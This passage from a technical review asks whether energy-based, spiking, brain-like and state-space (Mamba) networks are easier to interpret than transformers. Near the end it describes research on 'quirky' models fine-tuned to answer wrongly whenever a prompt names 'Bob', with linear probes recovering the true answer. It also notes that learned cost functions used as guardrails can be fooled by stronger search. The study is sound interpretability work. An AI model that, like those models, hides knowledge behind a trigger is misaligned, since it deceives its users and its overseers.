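where each row of X is a pattern that the network should remember. The stored patterns are meant to be minima of the energy, so that a damaged pattern rolls back to the original. If the network stores only (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts from (−1, 1, −1, −1), the energy is −2. One update restores the stored pattern, at an energy of −8, and further updates leave it there.

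A person can read this energy function because its minima come from a list of known patterns. But the mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is not on the list, is also a minimum, with the same energy of −8.

The original design can hold relatively few patterns. Later versions use other energies and store far more, and one of them turns out to be closely related to the transformer. Its state ξ and stored patterns x_i are lists of ordinary numbers, and its energy, leaving out constants, is

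E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ

The gradient of the second term is ξ itself, so a downhill step with η = 1 cancels the old state and leaves

ξ ← Σ_i softmax_i(β x_i · ξ) x_i

The new state is an average of the stored patterns, weighted by how well each one matches the old state. Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, recognised this as the attention mechanism. The state is the query, the stored patterns are the keys, β is 1/√d, and multiplying the result by another trained matrix gives the usual weighted sum of values. On this reading, an attention head takes one step downhill in the energy of a memory made up of the tokens it can attend to. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) cites their theoretical guarantee that a single step brings such a network extremely close to a steady state.

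*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) shows that both attention and MLP layers can be understood as energy updates if they share some of their weights. *NRGPT* (2025) modifies a GPT-style model so that inference explores an energy landscape. It reports good results on Shakespeare, nested list operations and a larger collection of web text.

If attention descends an energy, then having an energy can't distinguish readable networks from unreadable ones. A head's energy also measures something different from E(x, y). It is low when the query closely matches a stored key, whether or not the model's answer is right. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and therefore its own energy, so no single quantity is guaranteed to fall from the first layer to the last.

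### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru et al., 2025) uses a transformer to compute the energy of an answer. For text, the network receives the preceding tokens and a candidate for the next one, and returns a single number, the energy. The candidate is a probability distribution over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It starts out random, and the model refines it by gradient descent on the energy. Training adjusts the weights so that the final candidate is closer to the actual next token.

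This takes a lot of compute because training has to differentiate through the descent. For a model with N parameters, an ordinary transformer needs about 2N operations per token for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, or 6N in total. One energy step needs a forward pass and two backward passes, or 10N. The sequence is also twice as long, because it contains a candidate alongside every observed token, which brings the total to 20N per step. Most of the researchers' pretraining runs used two steps, so training took about 6.7 times as much compute as for a comparable transformer.

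The energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than transformers as training data increased, though the advantage was slight when the researchers compared total computation. One energy-based model was a little worse than its transformer counterpart at predicting text like its training data (perplexity 33.4 against 31.4; lower is better) but better on three of four other datasets. Taking extra descent steps and choosing among several candidates improved its predictions by up to 29%. The largest models had about 800 million parameters, so the prediction that the approach would overtake transformers at commercial scale is an extrapolation.

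The energies seem to track uncertainty. They fell quickly for predictable words such as "the" and "but", and stayed higher for words such as "fox" and "problem". In a video, the energy was high while the frame was mostly empty, dropped as a blue garment came into view and rose again when it disappeared. The definition of energy doesn't guarantee these observed patterns, because they involve comparisons between different contexts. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities already measure uncertainty in text. The benefit is more convincing for video, where standard transformers have no comparable score.

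The language models were trained with only two or three descent steps per prediction, because training became unstable with more. A researcher therefore sees only a couple of intermediate guesses for each token, while most of the computation happens inside the transformer that produces the energy.

The score can also be wrong in a way that matters for control. When the researchers generated several candidates and kept the one with the lowest energy, choosing among ten was sometimes worse than choosing among two, especially early in training. The wider search had probably found a bad answer to which the model wrongly gave a low energy. More training data reduced the problem, but it remains a concern for any system that minimises a learned cost, including LeCun's guardrails, because a more powerful search is more likely to find bad answers that the cost function scores as good. *Metacognitive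 Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026), a follow-up, still chooses the answer with the lowest energy.

The most impressive results so far come from *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), which trained much smaller networks, with 1.8 million parameters, on hard puzzles. Here descent changes a hidden state z instead of the answer itself, and a linear readout turns z into a completed grid. The model solved 99.4% of 422,786 difficult Sudoku puzzles at the first attempt, and 99.9% when it made five attempts and kept the one with the lowest energy. At similar accuracy, it used up to 345 times less computation per puzzle than EqR, an earlier looped model. It found the labelled shortest path in 87.4% of large mazes.

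The energy clearly helped in these experiments. When the researchers kept the same training setup but had the network output the next state directly, first-attempt accuracy on Sudoku fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. Correct solutions also tended to end at lower energies than incorrect ones, and a small gradient was a good signal that the model could stop. But some runs settled in minima that corresponded to wrong answers. An observer can decode the grid at each step and see which cells have changed, but it is harder to find out why they changed. Chen and colleagues concede that hidden states don't provide an explicit trace comparable to a chain of thought.

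### Looking inside the energy function

*Behavior Learning (BL)* (2026), which proposes a more transparent alternative, states the main objection to energy-based models, that they typically use black-box networks to learn "an opaque energy function with little regard for interpretability". An energy score measures how bad an answer is but doesn't show why. A high energy for a Sudoku grid could mean that a row contains two sevens or that the network has misjudged a valid solution. The cause was visible in the parabola example because a person had written each term. An Energy-Based Transformer computes the entire energy with a deep network, so finding out how it reached a score requires the same probes, patching and circuit analysis as any other transformer.

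Every descent step in an energy-based model follows the slope of the energy, so the energy necessarily helps determine the answer, whereas a variable that a probe detects may not. An investigator therefore knows which quantity to explain, although explaining it is still the hard part.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no separate published study that takes apart the network inside a trained energy-based reasoner and works out how it computes the energy. *Energy-Based Reasoners* comes closest, in a short appendix passage. The model's energy is a sum of contributions from individual cells, and in the maze task, cells on the path contributed negative values. A longer path could therefore have lower energy than a shorter one, which rewarded detours. After a change to the last step of the calculation prevented any cell from contributing less than zero, path cells contributed more energy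 than open ones.

Here, the explicit score let the researchers find a specific fault in the objective and correct it in the design, because they had built the energy as a sum over cells that a person can point to on a map. But each cell's contribution still depends on the rest of the maze through the attention layers, and the researchers didn't trace how those layers compute it.

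## The case for spiking and brain-like networks

Brain-like designs change the interior of a network, whereas an energy function adds a score to a network whose interior may be as hard to read as any transformer's. A nerve cell in the brain is silent most of the time and connects directly to only a small fraction of the other cells, and supporters expect artificial networks with these properties to be easier to follow. The term "brain-like" covers systems ranging from a controller with 19 neurons to language models with tens of billions of parameters, and some of them don't use spikes.

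### How a spiking unit works

The standard spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Its state is a single number, the voltage v. At each step the unit keeps a fixed share λ of its old voltage and adds the input I. If the result u reaches the threshold θ, the unit emits a spike and its voltage drops by θ:

u_t = λ v_{t−1} + I_t

s_t = 1 if u_t ≥ θ, otherwise 0

v_t = u_t − θ s_t

With a leak of λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.4, a unit that starts from zero behaves as follows:

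| Step | Voltage after leak and input | Spike | Voltage carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.76 | no | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.084 | yes | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.476 | no | 0.476 |
| 5 | 0.828 | no | 0.828 |
| 6 | 1.145 | yes | 0.145 |

An input of 0.5 also produces the first spike at step 3, but produces four spikes in the first ten steps instead of three. An input of 0.1 never produces a spike, because the leak removes almost as much as the input adds once the voltage is close to 1.

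Between spikes, the neuron's state follows the same kind of linear update as a state-space layer. The spike is a sudden jump, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Gradient descent can't use this derivative, so developers usually replace it during training with the slope of a smooth curve, called a surrogate gradient. The jump also complicates fixed-point analysis, which needs a derivative.

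Sparse connections and rare spikes could make it much easier to trace causes. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and each receives signals from ten others. An investigator who wants to know why one unit fired has ten direct sources to check, compared with 1,000 in a fully connected network. One step further back, there are at most 100 more. If only 5% of the units fire at any step, the investigator can rule out most of these sources too, because units that don't fire send no signal.

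But a unit's state also includes its voltage, which a recording of the spikes alone wouldn't show. The unit at step 2 in the table and a unit with a voltage of zero are both silent, but another input of 0.4 will make only the first one fire.

The timing of spikes may also carry information. Over ten steps, a unit can produce 1,024 patterns of spikes but only 11 different counts. If a network uses only the count, a researcher can treat the unit much like an ordinary neuron with a value from 0 to 10. If it uses the timing, a probe trained on counts could not distinguish between the 120 patterns that contain exactly three spikes, and the researcher would have to work out which differences between them matter.

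### A controller with 19 neurons

In 2020, Mathias Lechner and colleagues presented neural circuit policies, small recurrent networks that steer a car, as a way to make driving systems auditable. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes the design. The controller has 19 neurons, and its wiring follows the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, in which close to 90% of the possible connections are absent. Signals pass from sensory neurons to interneurons, then to command neurons and then to motor neurons. Most of the feedback loops are between the interneurons and the command neurons.

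These neurons don't spike. They are liquid time-constant units, whose voltage x changes continuously:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f(x, I)) x + f(x, I) A

Here τ is a fixed time constant, A is the voltage towards which the input pulls the unit, and f is a trained function of the voltage and the input I. The unit forgets faster as f rises. If τ is one second, the voltage fades with a time constant of one second when f is 0 and a tenth of a second when f is 9. The name "liquid" refers to this variation in the time constant. Mamba's step size similarly lets the input control how quickly the state fades.

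The claim that such circuits are readable predates the driving controller. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) describes them as "interpretable at the cell level". Its evidence comes from simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, performed by a circuit that the worm uses to withdraw from touch. In the trained circuit, four named neurons kept the pole from falling to the left, and four others controlled the right side. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018) adds a method for relating each neuron's activity to that of a motor neuron. As a small rover parked itself, two of the neurons became active during left turns.

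These observations are correlations, so a neuron that is active during left turns may not cause them. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) uses decision trees to relate a neuron's response to quantities such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, then removes neurons to see how the driving changes. One neuron in a neural circuit policy made finer adjustments when the car was to the right of the centre. In a simulated running robot, the same approach identified movements critical to failures such as flipping forwards. This is closer to an audit, because it connects what a neuron does to a specific way the system can fail.

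There are two reasons to doubt that the dynamics explain this success. The method uses recorded responses and doesn't require knowing the liquid equation, so it should work on other small networks. The network also has only 19 neurons, few enough to plot on one page, whereas Mamba-130M carries about 31,000 times as many numbers from token to token. The published comparisons include a randomly wired circuit with 28 synapses, but apparently not a transformer of similar size. That comparison would help separate the effect of the design from the effect of scale.

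The 19-neuron controller is only part of the driving system. A convolutional network, the standard design for processing images, turns the camera picture into the signals the controller receives. An investigator may be able to explain how the controller responds to the edge of the road without knowing how the system recognises the edge or why it might mistake a shadow for one.

### The Dragon Hatchling

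The Dragon Hatchling applies similar ideas to language. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a network of n neurons that stores its short-term memory in the connections between them. The researchers work at Pathway, the company developing the model. The memory follows Hebb's rule, which biologists often summarise as "neurons that fire together wire together". Leaving out normalisation and the treatment of token positions, the strength of the connection between neurons i and j is

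σ_t(i, j) = σ_{t−1}(i, j) + y_t(i) x_t(j)

where x and y are two sets of activations, with y coming from the layer below. If y_t(i) is 0.5 and x_t(j) is 0.8, the connection grows by 0.4. If either is zero, the connection stays as it was.

The network sets negative activations to zero, and in trained models only about 5% of activations are above zero at any token. Kosowski and colleagues did not add a training penalty to produce this sparsity.

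The Dragon Hatchling paper compares its design with transformers modelled on GPT-2, at sizes from 25 million to 800 million parameters. All the models learned to predict and translate European Parliament proceedings in English, Polish and Czech from about three passes through 380 megabytes of text. A version of the Dragon Hatchling with extra gates matched the transformer at every size. The comparison is fair, but it covers a narrow task and uses a transformer design from 2019.

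For the legibility experiments, the researchers used a model with 49,152 neurons, eight layers and about 38 million parameters. They searched for connections that distinguished sentences containing a concept from sentences without it. One connection, which they named the "currency synapse", grew stronger after "British Pound" and after the French "livre sterling". Another responded to the names of countries.

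The currency synapse was tested on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency, all written by ChatGPT. A Mann–Whitney test compared every sentence in one set with every sentence in the other. The synapse was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95% of the pairs (a score of 2,368 out of a possible 2,500).

So a single connection can carry reliable information about a topic, across two languages, in a fairly small model. Kosowski and colleagues claim much more when they call interpretability of the state "an inherent feature" of the architecture. Their contrast sentences were about politics, so the connection may stand for something broader than currencies, such as prices or trade. A few readable connections also provide little evidence about the rest of a very large network. To find out whether the model uses the connection, a researcher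 would have to change its strength and see whether the translation changes.

A further difficulty is that the trained model doesn't store these connections. A complete table for 49,152 neurons would have 2.4 billion entries in every layer. The model keeps a compressed version instead, with 256 numbers per neuron, each of which is a weighted sum over many connections:

ρ_t = E σ_t

The researchers had to reconstruct σ from a record of the activations. The model's later behaviour depends on ρ, and many different tables of connections give the same ρ. The currency synapse is therefore a quantity that an investigator can calculate, not a number in the model's explicit state. That state is also very large, with about 100 million numbers over eight layers, more than twice the number of weights. Pythia-160M's cache would reach that size after about 5,500 tokens.

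The local wiring is likewise more a description of the model than a property of the network that Pathway trained. In the theoretical version, each neuron sends messages along its own connections. In the trained version, all neurons contribute to one shared message of 256 numbers, which they all receive back. Kosowski and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent apart from normalisation steps, but the models generally don't train without any normalisation. To recover a wiring diagram, they multiplied two weight matrices and discarded small values. For 8,192 neurons in one model, a strict cut-off left 46,820 of 67 million possible connections. These connections clustered more than those in random networks, which supports the idea that training produces some modular structure.

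A model-merging experiment tested this modularity more directly. The researchers trained one copy of a model on French and another on Portuguese, then placed their neurons side by side without further training. The combined model translated both languages into English almost as well as the separate models, with losses of 0.40 and 0.39 against their 0.36 and 0.34 (lower is better). Translation out of English was much worse, with losses of 0.77 and 0.86 against 0.31 and 0.33, and the combined model mixed Spanish, French and Portuguese in the same sentence. The parts were evidently not independent, although they were separable enough to combine.

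The number of active neurons may be easier to use than any single connection. Kosowski and colleagues gave a model with 65,536 neurons a random eight-letter word eight times in a row. In the second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of the neurons were active while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5% once it was repeating. An observer could therefore see when the input was new to the model without training a probe. But even 2.5% is more than 1,600 neurons in one layer, which is too many for a person to check easily.

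Independent work has so far tested whether the model trains, but not whether it is easy to inspect. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) reports that a 25.3-million-parameter model trained on 100 million bytes of Polish converged and wrote grammatically plausible sentences. The note describes the original interpretability results as "compelling probes", but not a benchmark against sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis. On the Hugging Face discussion page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, its developers said they planned to release notebooks with the synapse experiments, which would make them easier to repeat. As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of the currency result.

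Pathway's follow-up paper, *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), moves away from inspection. It describes a 150-million-parameter model trained for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a system has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Allowed two attempts, the model solved 29.5% of 400 public puzzles at about $0.0007 each. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial transformer-based model, solved 34.2% at its low setting for roughly 11 times the cost.

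The researchers studied the model through its inputs and outputs. For example, they asked it to sort coloured bars by height after showing it examples with two to four bars. It was almost always right with up to five bars, but got only 8 of 24 outputs right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. These results help show where the model fails, but the same test would work on a transformer. The paper doesn't report anything like the currency synapse.

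Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because Pathway keeps the dimensions and exact update rules secret. The audit that the paper calls independent was done by its own co-authors from Bielik AI and New York University, who had no access to the weights. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper and an investor in Pathway, also replicated the score, according to the newsletter *reasoning for a tenth of a cent*. These checks support the benchmark result but don't test whether anyone can read the state. The model also works without writing out its intermediate steps, which Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, presents as an advantage in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026).

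### Spiking language models

Developers of spiking language models mostly aim instead to use less energy. A spike is either present or absent, so a unit can add a stored weight when a spike arrives, rather than multiply two numbers, and do nothing otherwise.

SpikeGPT, an early example, is more like other recurrent models than its name suggests. *SpikeDecoder* (2026) notes that it uses the recurrent RWKV design in place of attention and still multiplies ordinary numbers at various points. *SpikeVox* (2025), which builds a speech-therapy system on SpikeGPT, describes the model's units as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that encode information in the rate of spikes. Inspecting SpikeGPT may therefore not require reading precise spike times, but a record of its spikes may not show everything it computes, since some of the computation uses ordinary numbers.

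Several other models are only partly spiking. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) notes that SpikeLM and SpikeLLM keep softmax attention and ordinary activations in their MLP layers. *SpikeDecoder* proposes a GPT-style model in which every part spikes. Because a transformer can have spiking units, spiking and recurrence over tokens are separate choices.

The largest models in this group come from the SpikingBrain project and have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Chou and colleagues (2025) developed units with an adaptive threshold and three ways of encoding numbers as spikes. According to the successor report, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the smaller model produced its first output token more than 100 times faster on an input of 4 million tokens, and the theoretical energy saving was more than 40-fold compared with standard 16-bit arithmetic.

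Spikes probably contribute little to the speed figure. The smaller model uses linear attention, which requires computation in proportion to the length of the text, while ordinary attention requires computation in proportion to the square of the length. The energy figure is calculated for the arithmetic rather than measured with a power meter. Both figures come from the developers and describe efficiency, not legibility.

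The training method is another reason to doubt how much easier these models would be to read. The project converts existing language models, so the new models may well inherit the overlapping concepts that make ordinary transformers hard to interpret. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recovered a circuit from the spikes of a large language model.

### Dynamics or sparsity?

A brain-like design may perform well, or be easy to read, for reasons unrelated to the brain. The developers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network, credited its brain-inspired architecture for its 41% score on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the performance came from "an unexpected source". Similar tests of legibility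 would have to vary a network's state, size and sparsity separately.

Kosowski and colleagues, who developed the Dragon Hatchling, write that the selectivity of its synapses "stems directly from sparsity of neuron activations". Transformers can have sparse activations too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps only the most active units in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero. Its main model scored 0.866 on AutoInterp, an automatic measure of how well short descriptions account for what neurons do, and its circuits were compact enough for a person to read. Sparse weights seem to help as well. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), one neuron responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced".

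Even a transformer without special training can have units as selective as the currency synapse. The synapse ranks a 0.95 share of pairs correctly, which is the same as an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists an AUROC of 1.000 for a neuron whose description links it to the word "hot", and 0.852 for one linked to the symbol for degrees Celsius. A single selective unit is therefore weak evidence for a new architecture. The sentences and tasks differ, so these numbers don't show which design is easier to read.

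A Hebbian memory might also offer information that sparsity does not. An active neuron in a sparse transformer indicates what the model is processing at one token, while a connection that grows when two neurons are active together could indicate what the model has retained from earlier text. An explicit state should make this kind of information available. To use it, investigators would need a model that stores these connections in a directly readable form, but the trained Dragon Hatchling compresses them into sums.

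A better test would be to train recurrent and attention-based models of the same size on the same text, each with and without a limit on the number of active units. Researchers could then use the same sentences to search all four models for units that track a concept, and alter those units to see whether the output changes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

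## The case that the architecture makes little difference

If sparsity can make a transformer's neurons as selective as those of a brain-like network, the choice between attention and recurrence may matter less for inspection than it seems. Researchers who take this view argue mathematically that a state-space layer computes something very close to attention, so tools made for attention should also work on it. They also cite empirical evidence that trained models of both kinds contain much the same things.

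### Unrolling the recurrence into attention

Ali and colleagues begin with the update for one Mamba channel, h_t = A_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, and an empty state before the first token. Substituting each step into the next, and leaving out the D term, gives these outputs for a text of three tokens:

y_1 = C_1 B_1 x_1

y_2 = C_2 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2

y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

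The state no longer appears. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the same holds for a text of any length:

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} α_{t,s} x_s

α_{t,s} = C_t (A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{s+1}) B_s

An attention head also produces a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so Ali and colleagues call the table of coefficients α a hidden attention matrix. Each coefficient has three parts. B_s sets how strongly the layer writes token s into the state, the product of the A terms is the share that remains at token t, and C_t sets how the layer reads the state at token t.

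Take a channel with a single state entry, where A_2 = 0.9 and A_3 = 0.5, the B values are 1, 0.1 and 0.5, and the C values are 1, 2 and −1. The hidden attention matrix is then:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Output 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Output 3 | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

For the inputs 2, 1 and 4, the last row gives −0.9 − 0.05 − 2 = −2.95. The recurrence gives the same answer. Its state takes the values 2, 1.9 and 2.95, and C_3 reverses the sign of the last one.

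The matrix divides the final state, 2.95, into contributions from each token, which the number alone doesn't show. This solves one of the problems with reading a recurrent state. But building the matrix requires keeping A_t, B_t and C_t for every token. This record grows with the text, as a key–value cache does, so the fixed size of the state doesn't help with this kind of inspection.

Unlike ordinary attention weights, Mamba's coefficients can be negative and have no fixed total. They also depend on more tokens. A transformer computes the score for a pair of tokens, before softmax, from only the vectors at those two positions. In Mamba, every token in between also multiplies the coefficient by a factor, so one token with a large step size can erase everything before it.

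Mamba also has far more of these matrices than a transformer. Each entry of the state has its own, and the layer adds up the 16 in each channel. A layer of Mamba-130M has 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 matrices, while a layer of Pythia-160M has 12, one for each attention head. The ratio is 2,048, in line with Ali and colleagues' general estimate of three orders of magnitude. The matrices in a layer share a pattern, since the channels differ only in their decay rates and step sizes. Even so, there are too many for a person to look through for each layer and text, so researchers usually average over the channels, which hides differences between them.

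Ali and colleagues used such averages to adapt attention rollout, which estimates how much each input affects the output by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. They report that the resulting explanations scored about as well for Mamba as for transformers on image classifiers of similar size.

The algebra is exact, but it holds for a randomly initialised Mamba layer as well as a trained one, so it can't show that the two designs learn the same thing. It also doesn't remove the recurrent bottleneck. Anything the first thousand tokens contribute to a channel's later outputs must still pass through 16 numbers, which limits the attention patterns the channel can produce.

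### Tools built on hidden attention

A more practical test is whether methods designed for attention give useful results on Mamba. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) applies attention knockout, which blocks the connection between two tokens and measures how much worse the model's answer gets. The connection is blocked by setting α_{t,s} to zero in Mamba, where a transformer would have an attention weight set to zero.

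The study used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in the comparison could complete correctly. For each prompt, the researchers blocked the last token from receiving information from the subject ("Beats Music"), the words expressing the relation ("is owned by"), or other positions. Each test applied the block across nine consecutive layers.

Blocking the subject in the layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The pattern held across several model sizes, although blocking nine layers disrupted the smallest models much more, since nine layers are 37.5% of a 24-layer network. All three designs therefore seem to move information about the subject to the end of the sentence at a similar relative depth.

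Other results differed. GPT-2 relied on the relation words in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on them only in later layers. GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the text, but the Mamba models did not. Two other transformers, Llama 3 and Mistral, gave results similar to each other and different from Mamba's, so GPT-2 doesn't appear to be an exception among transformers.

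One result is a reason for caution about the method. In the original Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. Blocking a connection sometimes seems to do more than stop information from flowing along it, and the same may be true of the other knockouts.

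The researchers also ran a test that has no direct counterpart in a transformer. They sorted the features in each layer by their trained decay rates and blocked either the slowest third or the fastest third. Blocking the slow features had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fast ones had little or no effect. In this test, the recurrent design gave the researchers extra information, because the weights alone indicated which features would carry facts from one token to another.

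Hidden attention also leaves out part of the layer. The x_s in the equations isn't quite token s, because the short convolution has already mixed in earlier tokens, and the result has passed through an activation function called SiLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^{−z})

SiLU makes it impossible to divide the result exactly between the tokens. Suppose two tokens contribute 1 and −1 to the same sum. Their sum is 0, and SiLU(0) = 0. Applying SiLU to each contribution separately gives 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46.

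In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) accept this error as an approximation and follow each token's contribution through the convolution, the recurrence, the gate and the output matrix. They add the contributions of all channels as vectors and measure the length of the sum, which gives one map per layer instead of a thousand or more.

They tested the method on small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. The right answer is known in this task, because each copied token should depend on the matching token in the original string or on its immediate neighbours. For Mamba-2, the maps had an average precision of 0.86 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 for plain hidden attention. The improvement for the original Mamba was much smaller, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.47, depending on the variant.

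The maps can also help diagnose mistakes. When Pitorro and Treviso gave a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 a text containing several keys and numbers and asked for the number that went with one key, it returned the wrong one. The map showed that the model had not focused consistently on the right key.

A third method, relevance propagation, works backwards through the layers to divide the model's output score among the inputs. The relevance entering a layer should equal the relevance leaving it, or some inputs will be assigned too much or too little. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found that the basic version of the method breaks this rule at three places in Mamba: the SiLU function, the selective recurrence and the gate that multiplies the recurrence's output.

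The gate is the easiest example to follow. Its output is the product of two quantities that both depend on the same input. In the simplest case, y = x · x. The basic method multiplies the gradient by the input, so if x is 3, the output is 9 but the relevance is 6 × 3 = 18. The correction treats half of the output as a constant, which reduces the relevance to 9. For the recurrence, the correction treats A_t, B_t and C_t as constants, which is also how the hidden attention matrix works.

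One test of the explanations removes parts of the input in order of estimated relevance and measures how quickly the model's output changes. On a vision version of Mamba, relevance propagation corrected for the recurrence scored 4.72, against 2.68 for the better of two methods based on hidden attention (higher is better). Without the correction, it scored 0.14. Relevance propagation therefore transfers to Mamba, but only after someone works out how the selective recurrence affects it.

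The methods don't always agree. In the copying test by Pitorro and Treviso, MambaLRP had an average precision of only 0.22 on the original Mamba, lower than plain hidden attention. On translation, it matched words between the two languages better than LATIM with all layers combined, but worse than LATIM on the best single layer. An investigator can't yet assume that any one of these tools correctly shows what a Mamba model attended to.

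All three miss the effect a token has by making the layer forget earlier tokens. In the worked example, token 3 has A_3 = 0.5, so it halves what the layer had stored about token 1. This changes token 1's contribution to the output from −1.8 to −0.9, but the change isn't attributed to token 3 in any cell of the matrix, because the calculation treats A_3 as fixed. A word that makes the layer forget may therefore matter a great deal and still appear irrelevant. Ordinary attention maps have a similar limitation, since they show how much weight each token received but not why.

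### Reading predictions and hidden knowledge

The empirical argument is about what trained models contain. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applies several methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV with few changes.

One was the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An older method, the logit lens, feeds the residual stream at layer ℓ directly into the model's output layer. This often works badly because the earlier layers don't represent information in quite the form that the output layer expects. The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained matrix M_ℓ and vector b_ℓ for each layer:

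prediction_ℓ = output layer(M_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream, not the recurrent state.

Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three Mamba models with between 790 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a version of RWKV with 3 billion. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and the predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's early predictions were worse than those of the other models, and its earliest layers mostly decoded to the token the model had just read. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

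The other test, which is more relevant to safety, measures whether a probe can recover the correct answer from inside a model that has learned to give a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and a transformer called BTLM, which both have about 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on the same collection of text. They made 11 "quirky" versions of each model, one for each type of question. These versions answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob".

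They then trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and applied them to hard questions with "Bob". A successful probe would detect the correct answer even though the model was going to give another one. The table shows the average AUROC for three ways of training the probe, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Type of probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
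| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Mamba scored slightly higher here but slightly lower on a related task, in which the researchers used the probes' outputs to detect that a model had switched from "Alice" to "Bob" behaviour. On that task, these three methods scored 0.79 to 0.82 for Mamba and 0.84 to 0.85 for the transformer.

The type of question mattered much more than the architecture. Averaged over all the probes, both models scored 0.92 on questions about sentiment and about chance on squaring numbers. With only one pretrained model of each kind, differences of a few hundredths could easily come from the particular training runs. The results give no sign that recurrence makes hidden knowledge much easier or harder to find with a linear probe.

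### Comparing features in Mamba and Pythia

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M without choosing concepts in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, then recorded how strongly each feature responded to each of a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature whose responses had the highest correlation with it.

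A search over so many candidates will always find some correlation, so the average correlation means little without a baseline. The researchers used three. They repeated the search with a random autoencoder that had the same number of features and the same sparsity, and they compared Pythia with another Pythia model trained from a different random start. They also compared two autoencoders trained separately on the same Pythia model, which shows how much the features vary between autoencoder training runs.

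| What Pythia's features were matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A random autoencoder | below about 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia, with a second autoencoder | 0.806 |

Switching from a transformer to Mamba accounts for only 0.044 of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1. Retraining the autoencoder accounts for 0.194, and retraining the transformer for another 0.081. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the correlation with the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the correlation with the best match in the other Pythia model. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers would typically match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

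Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with other datasets and autoencoders, and with models of 2.8 billion parameters. At that size, the average was 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for a second Pythia model. They also found that Mamba and transformers complete repeated patterns with a similar induction circuit, although Mamba stores the relevant information one position later.

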